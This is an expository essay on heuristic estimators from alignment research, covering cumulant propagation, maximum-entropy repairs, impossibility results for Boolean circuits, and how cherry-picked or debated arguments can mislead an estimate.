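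Lyu and Pak studied large square tables in which the row and column totals take just two values, Cn and B times Cn. They proved that the heuristic greatly undercounts these tables once B exceeds 1 + √(1 + 1/C), which is about 2.4 when C is 1. The true count changes its behaviour at that point, but the estimate changes smoothly. Wu (2020), in *Asymptotic Enumeration of Binary Contingency Tables and Comparison with Independence Heuristic*, proved that the heuristic instead overestimates when the entries can only be 0 or 1, again for tables whose totals take two values.

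Good's heuristic is still a sensible first guess, which further arguments like these proofs should change. But the proofs show that a natural merger can be badly wrong in either direction, and that discovering the error can take decades. We can't tell which way the error will go from the presumption that rows and columns are independent.

### How far the merger answers the worry

Christiano and colleagues use the Hamiltonian example to illustrate a central difficulty in building a heuristic estimator. They saw the serious obstacle as a pair of arguments that could not plausibly be combined. By that standard the example is encouraging, because one more presumption of independence combined two estimates that had looked irreconcilable.

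However, the criterion requires only that a plausible merger exist. In the Nixon diamond, there were several ways to combine the two percentages and no reason to prefer one. The same problem can arise here. For the graph with three vertices, the average of S_out and S_in is −0.75, the merger formula applied directly gives −2.25, and splitting the cycles by sign gives −2.56. We have reasons to reject the first two, since averaging ignores S₀ and the direct formula is unsound for negative weights. But we found those reasons by thinking about this particular problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach and merges estimates by regression.

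Finding the merger also took some ingenuity. Someone had to think of sampling edges with probability proportional to their weights, which turned two seemingly unrelated averages into the probabilities of two events in the same experiment, and then notice that the events overlap. An estimator would have to make both steps itself or receive them as further arguments, and the paper gives no general procedure for either. The overlap matters because Christiano and colleagues require that repeating an argument change nothing. S_out and S_in are different arguments, but in the graph with the heavy edge they reflect the same fact, and an estimator that only checks for exact repetition would count it twice.

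More corrections may also be needed. Suppose there are again four vertices, and the edges between 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4, have weight 10 in both directions, while the other eight have weight 1. S₀, S_out, S_in and the merged estimate are all 1,536, so there is no conflict to resolve, but the true total is 402. The heaviest edges lead back and forth between two vertices, which a Hamiltonian cycle on four vertices cannot do. The correction for repeated edges increases the error, raising the estimate to about 3,200, because going from 1 to 2 and back uses two different edges. A further argument about return trips should lower the estimate, but the merger formula has no rule for including it.

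This would not surprise Christiano and colleagues, who believe that whenever an estimate fails in practice, its maker overlooked some heuristic argument. The heavy-tailed graphs fit that view, since the failure had a simple cause and a simple repair. But they learned of the failure by comparing estimates with true totals. An estimator that works only from the problem's structure could not make that comparison, and would depend on someone supplying the argument about repeated edges.

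## Missing correlations: defaults that cannot all hold

A short proof can rule out some bad estimates even when we don't know the true value. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z are random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y (the average of their product, since the means are 0) is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so an estimator sets it to 0 by default, treating the two as unrelated.

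Now suppose we want the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X,Z)

so the default leads to an estimate of −1.2. This is impossible, because a square is never negative. The two rules about Nixon contradict each other, but here a single default contradicts the known covariances.

We can write X as 0.9Y plus a remainder U, and Z as 0.9Y plus a remainder V. Neither remainder is correlated with Y, and each has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The covariance of U and V must therefore lie between −0.19 and 0.19. Cov(X,Z) is 0.81 plus that covariance, so it lies between 0.62 and 1. The maximum-entropy value is 0.81, which gives 0.42 for the average of the square.

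If we pick 0.81, we presume that U and V are independent. This is Tao's advanced heuristic again, since X and Z are both correlated with Y and we treat them as independent once we have allowed for Y. The presumption of independence gives a sensible answer when we apply it to U and V, but an impossible one for X and Z.

### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, the best general estimator Christiano and colleagues could design in 2022, makes this mistake. It estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit (a calculation made up of additions and multiplications) whose inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

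The crudest way to estimate a circuit's average output is to keep track of means alone. In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true average is 1, because the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, and the covariance here is 1 since z₂ appears in both factors.

Longer circuits need more than covariances. The covariance of a product XY with a third quantity Z, for example, depends on how all three vary together. Cumulants measure such relationships. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three, κ(X,Y,Z), is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances leave unexplained:

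E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X,Y)E[Z] + Cov(X,Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y,Z)E[X] + κ(X,Y,Z)

Larger products follow the same pattern. We split the variables into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each split, and add the results. If X and Y are independent, any cumulant that involves both of them and nothing else is zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore generalize the presumption of independence by assuming that any cumulant nobody has calculated is zero. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second really are zero.

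The algorithm works as follows:

1. An argument is a list of groups of quantities in the circuit whose cumulants are worth tracking. If there are several arguments, the algorithm merges their lists.
2. Starting from the inputs, the algorithm calculates the cumulant of each group on the list from the ones it already has. For an addition it adds cumulants, and for a multiplication it uses the splitting formula.
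3. Whenever it needs a cumulant that is not on the list, it uses 0.
4. Its estimate is the mean of the final quantity.

For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the algorithm needs to track only three cumulants besides the means: the variance of z₂, the covariance of z₂ with 1 + z₂, and the covariance of z₁ + z₂ with 1 + z₂. Each equals 1, and the algorithm computes the second from the first and the third from the second. If any is missing, the estimate falls back to 0.

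Lists reduce the amount of computation needed. A circuit with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of quantities and 166 million triples, and tracking every group of any size would take exponential time. Lists are also easy to merge, because the order of entries and any repeats don't matter.

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all of their desired properties except respect for proofs. The estimate of −1.2 is an example of this failure, from a list that includes every variance and covariance of X, Y and Z except Cov(X,Z). Longer chains can give even more negative estimates. Suppose five variables each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with their neighbors, and the list includes no other covariances. The estimated variance of X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄ + X₅ is then −2.2, and for the same alternating sum with 100 variables it is −78.2.

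### Three repairs

One repair is to replace a negative estimate with 0 when we give the estimator a proof that the quantity is a sum of squares. This breaks linearity, because the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² is now 0 while the estimates for its terms still add up to −1.2. To restore linearity, we could adjust only Cov(X,Z), which would have to be 0.6. But 0.6 is also impossible, because it makes the average of (X − 1.8Y + Z)² equal to −0.04.

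Christiano and colleagues also object that this repair throws away the information behind the original estimate, and that a value at the edge of what is possible is implausible. If the square averaged 0, Y would always be exactly halfway between X and Z.

Another option is to ignore the arguments that caused the trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, and Cov(A,B) and Cov(C,D) are both 1. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD as 1 × 1 = 1. An estimator that ignored the covariances would multiply the four means and return 0. But the covariances are good evidence about the product, and Christiano and colleagues worry that an estimator that ignored such evidence would end up ignoring nearly all of it.

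Maximum entropy is the best of the three. Its estimates come from an actual probability distribution, so the average of a square can't be negative. In the chain of five variables, it sets the covariance of variables k places apart to 0.9ᵏ, and the estimated variance rises from −2.2 to about 1.06. For chains like this one, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of variables. For other patterns of missing covariances, we can calculate all of them, which is slower but still takes polynomial time. With higher cumulants, neither method works in general.

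### When maximum entropy fails

The nth cumulant of a single variable is the cumulant of n copies of it. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0, and a fourth cumulant of 100, so it occasionally takes extreme values. If nobody has calculated the sixth cumulant, cumulant propagation sets it to 0 and estimates the average of X⁶ as 1,515.

The estimate for the average of (100X − X³)² is then −9,085. Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they take the average of X⁴ to be 100, but the variance contributes another 3, making it 103. The average of X⁶ must in fact be at least 103² = 10,609, so the sixth cumulant must be at least 9,094.

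Maximum entropy doesn't help, because no distribution with these cumulants has the highest entropy. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 0. We can raise that to about 100 by adding rare outliers. For example, values near ±100 with a total probability of one in a million add 100 to the average of X⁴ and only 0.01 to the variance. Values near ±1,000 with a total probability of one in ten billion also add 100, and they change the normal distribution even less.

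As the outliers get rarer, the entropy approaches that of the normal distribution without reaching it. The average of X⁶ rises from about a million in the first case to about 100 million in the second, and grows without limit. So maximum entropy gives no usable guess for the sixth cumulant.

Even when a maximum entropy distribution exists, it may be too hard to find. One exists when we know the joint distribution of any five of six variables but not the cumulant of all six, yet Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate its answer in polynomial time.

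Setting unknown cumulants to zero can still work well when they are small. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of neural networks with random weights. The method tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order, so it does not need an argument for which ones to track. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed random sampling that used the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

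This works because correlations between different neurons shrink as a network gets wider. Terms in which the same neuron appears more than once do not shrink, so Wu and colleagues had to treat them separately. The sixth cumulant of X is such a term, because it involves the same variable six times. Their results are averages over random networks, so they don't rule out large errors on a particular circuit.

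### Permanents of positive semidefinite matrices

Partial sums can produce impossible estimates too. To calculate the permanent of a square matrix, we pick one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible picks. An argument might calculate only some of these products, with the estimator using 0 as the sum of the rest. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning it could be a table of covariances, its permanent is a sum of squares and can't be negative. But the calculated products can have a negative total, which makes the estimate negative.

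For the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 along the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, the six products in the permanent are 1, three of 0.25 and two of −0.125, which sum to 1.5. An argument based only on the last two products gives an estimate of −0.25. Raising this estimate to 0 would mean assuming that the other four products exactly cancel these two, which we have no reason to expect.

Each pick is a way of rearranging the columns. Christiano and colleagues found a better estimate for cases where the rearrangements in the argument can be applied in any order with the same result, as the two in this example can. Each product then becomes a correlation between two random variables, and maximum entropy can fill in the missing correlations. In 2022 they knew of no efficient method for other cases. They wrote that if no estimate better than 0 were possible for a similar problem with variances, that would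 call some of their optimism into question.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues found a related difficulty in estimating products of jointly normal variables. They looked for estimators whose errors are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, and conjectured that the problem remains intractable even if nonlinear estimators are allowed.

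### Linearity and respect for proofs in Boolean circuits

An estimator can respect proofs and still be linear. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows this for Boolean circuits, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. The estimator estimates the share of inputs on which a circuit returns 1. He calls it linear if its estimate for a circuit is always the average of the estimates we get by fixing one of the input bits at 0 and at 1, and he says it respects proofs if its estimates satisfy every linear inequality about these shares that someone has proved.

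Neyman gives an efficient algorithm with both properties. It collects the proven inequalities and adds the equations relating circuits that differ only in which bits are fixed. It then uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy all these constraints, and extends them to other circuits. A proof about one circuit can therefore change the estimates for related circuits. This avoids the inconsistency that comes from raising only one estimate to 0.

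In one application, the proofs concern the average shares for families of similar logical formulas, and the algorithm's estimate is a linear regression. Neyman tested the regression on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and it explained 78% of the variation in the true shares.

One weakness of the algorithm is that many sets of estimates usually satisfy the constraints, and it returns whichever one it finds. Taking the center of the allowed region instead makes the estimates depend on irrelevant information, though it seems less arbitrary. If we know nothing about three circuits, the center gives 1/2 for each. If we then add a fourth circuit that returns 1 exactly when the other three all do, and use only the inequalities that hold for any four circuits related in this way, the estimate for the first circuit rises to 14/25.

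The algorithm can also return a share below 0 or above 1. We can prevent this for any one circuit by supplying a short proof, but not for all circuits at once. Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can have both properties and keep every estimate between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If P equaled PP, computers could quickly count the solutions to any problem in NP, which hardly any computer scientist expects.

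The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅." A single large circuit takes as input both the values of the variables and the positions of the "nots," and returns 1 if the values make every clause true. Two kinds of fact about this circuit have short proofs:

- The share for the whole circuit is (7/8)ᵏ, because randomly placed "nots" make each clause true with probability 7/8.
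- The share is 0 if we fix the bits in a way that makes some clause false.

Suppose an estimator has these proofs and keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. By linearity, its estimate of 0 for a false clause is an average of its estimates for individual inputs. None of these is negative, so they must all be 0. The remaining inputs, a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of the total, make every clause true. For the overall average to be (7/8)ᵏ, the estimate for each of them must be 1. The estimator is then right about every individual input, so by linearity it gives the exact share of solutions for any formula. But counting the solutions to such formulas is #P-hard.

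At least for Boolean circuits, then, any efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs will sometimes produce impossible estimates, so they are not just a defect of cumulant propagation. Neyman points out that an impossible estimate can be at least as accurate as a possible one. If the true share is 0.1, estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 are equally far off. But someone who needs a probability to make a decision can't use −0.2 without adjusting it.

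### The consistency check

Default logic would never conclude that Cov(X,Z) is 0. The rule "if Cov(X,Z) = 0 is consistent with what is known, conclude it" fails its consistency check, because the known covariances imply a value of at least 0.62. Default logic determines only that the value is between 0.62 and 1, whereas an estimator has to give a single number.

The check also takes a lot of computation, and even in propositional logic it helps make default reasoning harder than ordinary deduction. Cumulant propagation skips the check. Neyman's algorithm makes its estimates consistent, but only with the proofs that someone has supplied.

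For covariances, the check is whether we can fill in the blanks in a table to make it positive semidefinite. In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for resolving either of two questions. One was whether a fast algorithm could perform this check, and the other was about quickly finding a suitable matrix in a related problem. Nobody submitted a complete solution. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500 and concluded that the problems were hard.

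*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) later presented solutions based on semidefinite programming, a standard method for optimizing over such matrices. Their running time grows polynomially with the required precision, so each extra decimal place multiplies the running time. ARC had wanted logarithmic growth, where each extra decimal place only adds to it.

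A consistency check can also leave more than one answer. Suppose X, Y and Z have variance 1, nobody has calculated any of their covariances, and someone proves that X + Y + Z has variance 5. The three covariances must add up to 1. We can set any two of them to 0, but not all three, so default logic has three extensions. In each, one pair of variables is perfectly correlated and the other two pairs are uncorrelated. Maximum entropy gives each pair a covariance of 1/3, which is reasonable because nothing we know distinguishes the pairs. But an algorithm that accepts any consistent set of values could return any of the three extensions.

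## Cherry-picked terms of a sum

In an appendix on cherry-picking, Christiano and colleagues describe errors that are harder to spot than a negative estimate for a square. Every argument is a correct calculation and no default contradicts anything known, but the estimate is far from the truth because someone has chosen which calculations to show.

Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value. The default estimate for A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A is 1 raises it to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the total is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the true value. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require monotonic improvement, the attractive property that a new argument never makes an estimate less accurate. They don't expect even an ideal estimator to have it.

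This does little harm when nobody has chosen the argument. Over the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, learning A reduces the average squared error from 3 to 2, and it makes the estimate worse only a quarter of the time. But someone who knows all three values can choose one that misleads whenever the values are not all the same, which is three-quarters of the time.

### Selected digits

An example from the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues shows the same effect with real calculations. The example adds up the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any of the twenty digits, the natural estimate for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty are known, the estimate is 78, the exact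 sum.

Nine of the twenty digits are above 4.5, and they add up to 60. Without saying anything false, an advocate for a high total could show only those nine, and the estimate would be 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. An advocate for a low total could just as truthfully show only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and the estimate would be 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

Longer sums allow much larger errors. Suppose a sum with standard deviation ε has n terms of equal size, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Each term then has size ε/√n. About half of the terms are positive, and showing only those makes the estimate too high by about ε√n/2, which is 500 standard deviations for a million terms. Christiano and colleagues give the error as ε√n, leaving out the factor of a half.

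Calculating many of the terms in advance gives little protection. An honest party would have to calculate all but about 2,000 of the million terms to keep the possible error below one standard deviation.

### A sum that selected terms can push anywhere

We might hope that enough good arguments would eventually fix the estimate, so that later cherry-picking could not move it. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail for an infinite sum:

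X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

Here s is a constant between 1/2 and 1, and each f(x) is 1 or −1, with no discernible pattern. The estimator counts each term as 0 until someone calculates it, so its estimate for X is the sum of the terms calculated so far.

If the signs behave like independent coin flips, X is almost certainly finite. The average of X² is the sum of the squared terms, because the products of different terms average to zero. The squared terms are 1/x²ˢ, and their sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1. For s = 2/3, the sum is about 3.6, so X has a standard deviation of about 1.9.

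The positive terms alone have an infinite sum, since they make up about half of the terms and their sum grows like half the sum of 1/xˢ, which is infinite when s is at most 1. The same is true of the negative terms. X is finite only because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and an advocate who shows only one kind removes the cancellation.

For s = 2/3, the results are roughly as follows:

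| Range of x | Typical error after calculating every term in the range | Estimate after showing only the positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.55 | 14 |
| 1 to 1 million | 0.17 | 149 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 0.05 | 1,499 |

Honest calculation therefore gets close to X, but cherry-picking can always move the estimate away again. However many terms anyone has calculated, the remaining positive terms have an infinite sum, so an advocate can add enough of them to raise the estimate as high as they like. An opponent can then add negative terms to lower it as far as they like.

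If s were 1/2 or less, the squared terms would have an infinite sum, and X would almost certainly not be finite. If s were greater than 1, the positive terms would have a finite sum. With s = 2, for example, showing only those terms raises the estimate by about 0.8, less than one standard deviation.

### Debate

Another possible safeguard is to let two people debate, one trying to raise the estimate and the other trying to lower it. They take turns, making one calculation per turn. This works for the sum above. Each side does best to show its largest terms first. Since positive and negative terms are equally common, both sides reach about the same value of x after the same number of turns, and the estimate approaches X.

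Christiano and colleagues break the symmetry by letting each f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still 0 and the sum almost certainly finite, but the debate now goes wrong. The kth number with f(x) = 2 is near 3k, while the kth with f(x) = −1 is near 1.5k. On turn k, the side arguing for a high value therefore adds about 2/(3k)ˢ, and the other side subtracts about 1/(1.5k)ˢ.

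The first amount is larger by a factor of 2¹⁻ˢ, or 1.26 when s = 2/3. Each term on the high side is twice as far along the sequence. If s were 1, this would halve the terms and exactly cancel the advantage of having 2 instead of 1. With a smaller s, the terms shrink by less than half, so some of the advantage remains.

After k turns each, the estimate is about

(2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × (1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/kˢ)

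For s = 2/3, the standard deviation of X is about 2.7. After each side has taken a thousand turns, the estimate is about 5.5, which is on average two standard deviations too high. After a million turns each, it is about 59, or 22 standard deviations too high. The estimate grows without limit, even though both sides play as well as they can and every calculation is correct.

In this example, a judge who knew that −1 was twice as common as 2 could fix the problem simply by giving the low side two turns for each turn of the high side. After 1,000 turns for the high side and 2,000 for the low side, they would have covered nearly every term up to x = 3,000, and the typical error would be about 0.65. But the judge has to know how the helpful facts are distributed between the two sides. That is easy for a sequence defined by its probabilities, but much harder for arguments in general, which vary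 in length and in how hard they are to find.

### A bounded quantity that never settles

Both infinite sums are unbounded, meaning that nobody can prove an upper or lower limit on X. Christiano and colleagues show that the estimate can also fail to converge for a quantity that provably lies between two limits.

The quantity to estimate is the sum with random signs and s = 2/3, cut off at −1 and 1, so a total of 0.3 stays 0.3 but a total of 4 becomes 1. The formal definition uses partial sums so that the quantity exists even if the sum does not converge. By symmetry, the estimate starts at 0.

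An advocate for a low value now shows terms that add up to −100. The uncut total can only be above −1 if the remaining terms add up to more than 99. The sum of those terms has a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so the estimator gives this a probability of less than 0.1%, and its estimate falls below −0.99. An opponent then shows enough positive terms to bring the running total to 100, and the estimate rises above 0.99. There are always enough terms left for another swing, so this can go on forever even though the true value doesn't change.

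The figure of 100 is much larger than necessary. A running total of −10 would bring the estimate very close to −1, because the remaining terms would have to sum to more than 9, which is nearly five standard deviations. Reaching −10 takes only about 210 negative terms. About 1,400 positive terms would then bring the running total to 10, and the next swing would require about 4,500 negative terms in all.

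A proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 limits the error to 2, but an estimate that can fall anywhere in that range adds no information to the proof. Probabilities also have proven bounds, so knowing that a quantity is a probability does not rule out this problem. Christiano and colleagues add that combining this example with the one about debate gives a bounded quantity for which a debate would also swing back and forth forever.

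### When a reader can undo the selection

An estimator that simply adds up the terms it is shown ignores how they were selected. Economists have studied what a more suspicious reader can learn from selected facts. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has data about a product's quality and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. He can withhold any of the data but cannot lie. If the buyer can tell when something is being withheld, then in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

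This happens because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds. The salesman sells more by revealing the truth if it is better than that, and gains nothing by withholding it if it isn't.

The same reasoning improves the estimate for the twenty digits. Suppose we know that the first advocate calculated all twenty and reported every digit above 4.5. The other eleven must then be between 0 and 4. If we treat those five values as equally likely, their average is 2, so the estimate is 60 + 11 × 2 = 82 instead of 109.5. The true sum is 78.

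Selection can even reverse what a fact implies. In the infinite sum with random signs and s = 2/3, suppose an advocate for a high value is allowed to show one term and shows that f(5) = 1. The first four terms are larger in absolute value, so an advocate who knew them would have shown one of them if any had been positive. We can conclude that all four are negative, and the estimate should fall from 0 to about −2.2. A naive reader would instead raise it to 0.34, which would be right if the advocate had picked the number 5 at random.

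A reader can rarely look at everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer is not fooled on average but may not learn much.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the buyer can learn in a version of this model and then test it in a laboratory. An urn is either red or yellow. The letter A, the most favorable evidence for red, is on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. A sender sees the color of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and can show up to K of them to a receiver. The receiver guesses how likely the urn is to be red, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

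With K = 3, the predicted correlation between the color of the urn and the receiver's guess is 0.70 when the sender has three balls, 0.85 when the sender has ten, and 0.24 when the sender has fifty. A little selection helps the receiver because a sender with ten balls from the yellow urn has three As only 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence for red. With fifty balls, that figure rises to 89%, and three As are very weak evidence. Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed K the correlation approaches zero as N grows.

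The experiment had 414 student participants. As the theory predicts, receivers became more skeptical when senders had more balls to choose from. But they were not skeptical enough, and their guesses were too high in every version. A minority of senders avoided showing their most favorable balls when the urn was yellow, even though this cost them money. So the right amount of skepticism depends on the sender's motives as well as on N and K.

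The participants also knew N, which readers often don't. Milgrom suggested treating N as random and unverifiable but did not explore it, and Farina and colleagues extend their results to an unknown N only in a simple case. For the digits, the best estimate of the sum depends on how many the advocate calculated. It is 82 if the advocate calculated all twenty and showed the high ones, but 109.5 if the advocate calculated only nine and they all happened to be high.

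When an advocate shows only some terms of an infinite sum, a skeptical reader needs some idea of how far the advocate looked. The reader cannot assume that every omitted term is negative, because the total would then be minus infinity no matter how many positive terms the advocate had shown.

Competition between advocates can sometimes replace this knowledge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. It eliminates both in the twenty-digit example, where even the naive estimator gets 78 if one advocate shows all the high digits and the other shows all the low ones.

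The two debaters in the infinite sum also have completely opposed interests, but they never finish presenting their arguments. At every stage, each has shown only part of what would support its side, and the side with the more efficient arguments is ahead. Opposed interests help when the debaters can show everything relevant, or when a judge can correct for what they have left out.

### Selection without an intent to mislead

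Christiano and colleagues accept that an estimator can be systematically wrong when someone chooses the arguments to mislead it. They reply that anyone using untrusted arguments needs beliefs about how those arguments were selected. For instance, if we know that someone chose an argument because it raised the estimate the most, their failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. An estimator whose only input is a set of arguments can't take this into account.

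This is right, and the f(5) example shows how much difference it makes. It also means that a heuristic estimator is not enough when the arguments come from an interested party, because something else has to estimate what that party knew and wanted. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still regarded cherry-picked arguments as an open challenge.

They also maintain that the estimates are reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. The examples support this when the calculations are chosen independently of their results. Learning A reduces the error in A + B + C on average, and calculating the terms of the infinite sum in order brings the estimate steadily closer to X.

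Selection can cause errors even without any intent to mislead. In the sum where f(x) is 2 or −1, a helpful researcher with limited time might report the largest terms, whatever their sign, because they affect the total most. With s = 2/3, a term of 2/x²ᐟ³ at x = 2,828 is as large in magnitude as a term of −1/x²ᐟ³ at x = 1,000. If the researcher reports every term at least that large, they will include all the terms up to x = 1,000 but only the positive ones from there to 2,828. The estimate will be about 8.3 too high on average, or three standard deviations, which is a larger error than after a thousand turns each of the adversarial debate.

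This matters because heuristic arguments, such as the lists used in cumulant propagation, are usually meant to point out what is important. If large positive correlations are easier to notice than many small negative ones, even a list made honestly will give a biased estimate. The researcher could avoid the bias by saying how they made the list, but then the estimator would again need information about the selection.

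A researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes a plan to get the arguments from the training process by monitoring a model as it trains, detecting structure as it appears, and turning that structure into advice for an estimator. No advocate would choose the arguments, which would remove the most obvious source of cherry-picking. But the method would still detect some kinds of structure more easily than others, so its developers would have to check whether the structure it misses biases the estimate.

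### Badly behaved quantities

The last part of the reply is that the problem seems to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. Christiano and colleagues suggest that some condition similar to absolute integrability may guarantee convergence. For a sum, this would require the absolute values of the terms to have a finite total. The sum with s = 2 meets this requirement, but the sums with s between 1/2 and 1 do not. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to define the condition for quantities in general, and they find it disappointing that a proven bound is not enough.

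The condition would also have to limit the total of the terms' absolute values. That total is finite for any finite sum, yet in a sum of a million terms, selected terms can still move an estimate by 500 standard deviations.

The number of twin primes is a good test, because it is an ordinary quantity with a well-supported estimate. Someone could cherry-pick the corrections for small primes. For twin primes below one million, mentioning only that primes after 2 are odd doubles the raw estimate to 10,478, while mentioning only the corrections for 3 and larger primes reduces it to about 3,460. Both are far from the fully corrected figure of 6,917. But an opponent can quickly correct the estimate, because after the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and 7, all the others together change it by less than 4%.

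Individual calculations are harder to deal with. Suppose an estimator handles each number separately, starting from the more accurate number-by-number estimate of about 8,250. Someone then shows, one at a time, that each of the 8,169 actual pairs below one million is a pair of primes, and says nothing about the other numbers. The estimator raises its estimate for each of these pairs to 1 and leaves the rest almost unchanged, so the total nearly doubles. To reverse this with individual calculations, an opponent would have to go through most of the other numbers below a million.

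For large numbers, nobody could carry out this attack. There should be about 5 × 10⁷² twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶, so changing the estimate by even 1% would take around 5 × 10⁷⁰ calculations. The claim that well-behaved quantities are safe is therefore plausible if the total length of the arguments is limited. Without such a limit, an estimator of this kind could not meet the paper's goal that a good estimate should survive any further arguments.

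Cherry-picking might also be possible with short arguments, not just with the long lists of calculations used here. Christiano and colleagues say that if a subtler form of cherry-picking prevented convergence for arbitrary quantities, their goal would be impossible, which "would call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments." They had found no such example, but they do not prove that none exists. The twin prime corrections are mildly encouraging, since each is short and they soon run out. It is much less clear whether the same is true of the correlations in a large neural network.

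### Different facts or different rules

People who disagree about Nixon apply different default rules to the same facts. Two people who disagree about the twenty digits apply the same rule, counting each uncalculated digit as 4.5, but have seen different calculations. If they pool their calculations, they get a single estimate without any further presumption, whereas combining S_in and S_out required one.

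When readers are skeptical, some of the other kind of disagreement returns. Two readers who see the same nine high digits will give different estimates, 82 and 109.5, if they disagree about how many digits the advocate calculated. But this disagreement is about what the advocate did, and a record of the calculations would settle it.

Infinite sums come closer to having multiple extensions. For any finite set of calculations, the estimate is the same whatever order they arrive in, as the requirement about rearrangement demands. But in the nineteenth century Bernhard Riemann proved that when the positive and negative terms of a convergent series each have an infinite sum, we can rearrange the series to approach any total we like. Two people could therefore apply the same default to all the same terms in different orders, and their estimates would approach different limits. In default logic,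 different rankings of the rules produce different extensions in much the same way. With sums, though, there is usually a reason to prefer one order, because the definition of X adds the terms from x = 1 onwards.

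## Requiring an estimate to survive further arguments

Selected terms can push some estimates back and forth forever, so an estimate that looks reasonable now may not last. Christiano and colleagues' test for a good estimator includes whether its estimates last. The test starts with a quantity X, an informal heuristic argument about it, and the value μ that the argument supports. X might be the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, and μ the corrected estimate. An estimator accepts the informal argument if someone can write a formal version π for which Ẽ(X, π) = μ. Writing π may be laborious, but it should not require new ideas.

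An estimator that accepts good arguments might accept bad ones just as readily. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a stronger condition:

∃π : ∀{π₁, …, πₙ} ∋ π : Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

In words, there is some argument π such that every set of arguments containing π gives an estimate close to μ. The set can also include arguments that an adversary chose in order to mislead, and the same π has to work for every such set.

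How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the problem. For twin primes up to N, the allowed error as a fraction of the total shrinks to zero as N grows, because any larger correction would contradict Hardy and Littlewood's formula.

### The SHA-256 example

SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? If we presume the outputs are independent, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues say arguments that change this estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes.

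The small changes come from trying individual inputs. Each input that fails to give all zeros lowers the estimate by about 0.37 × 2⁻²⁵⁶. Lowering it by 2⁻¹²⁸ this way would take about 9 × 10³⁸ inputs.

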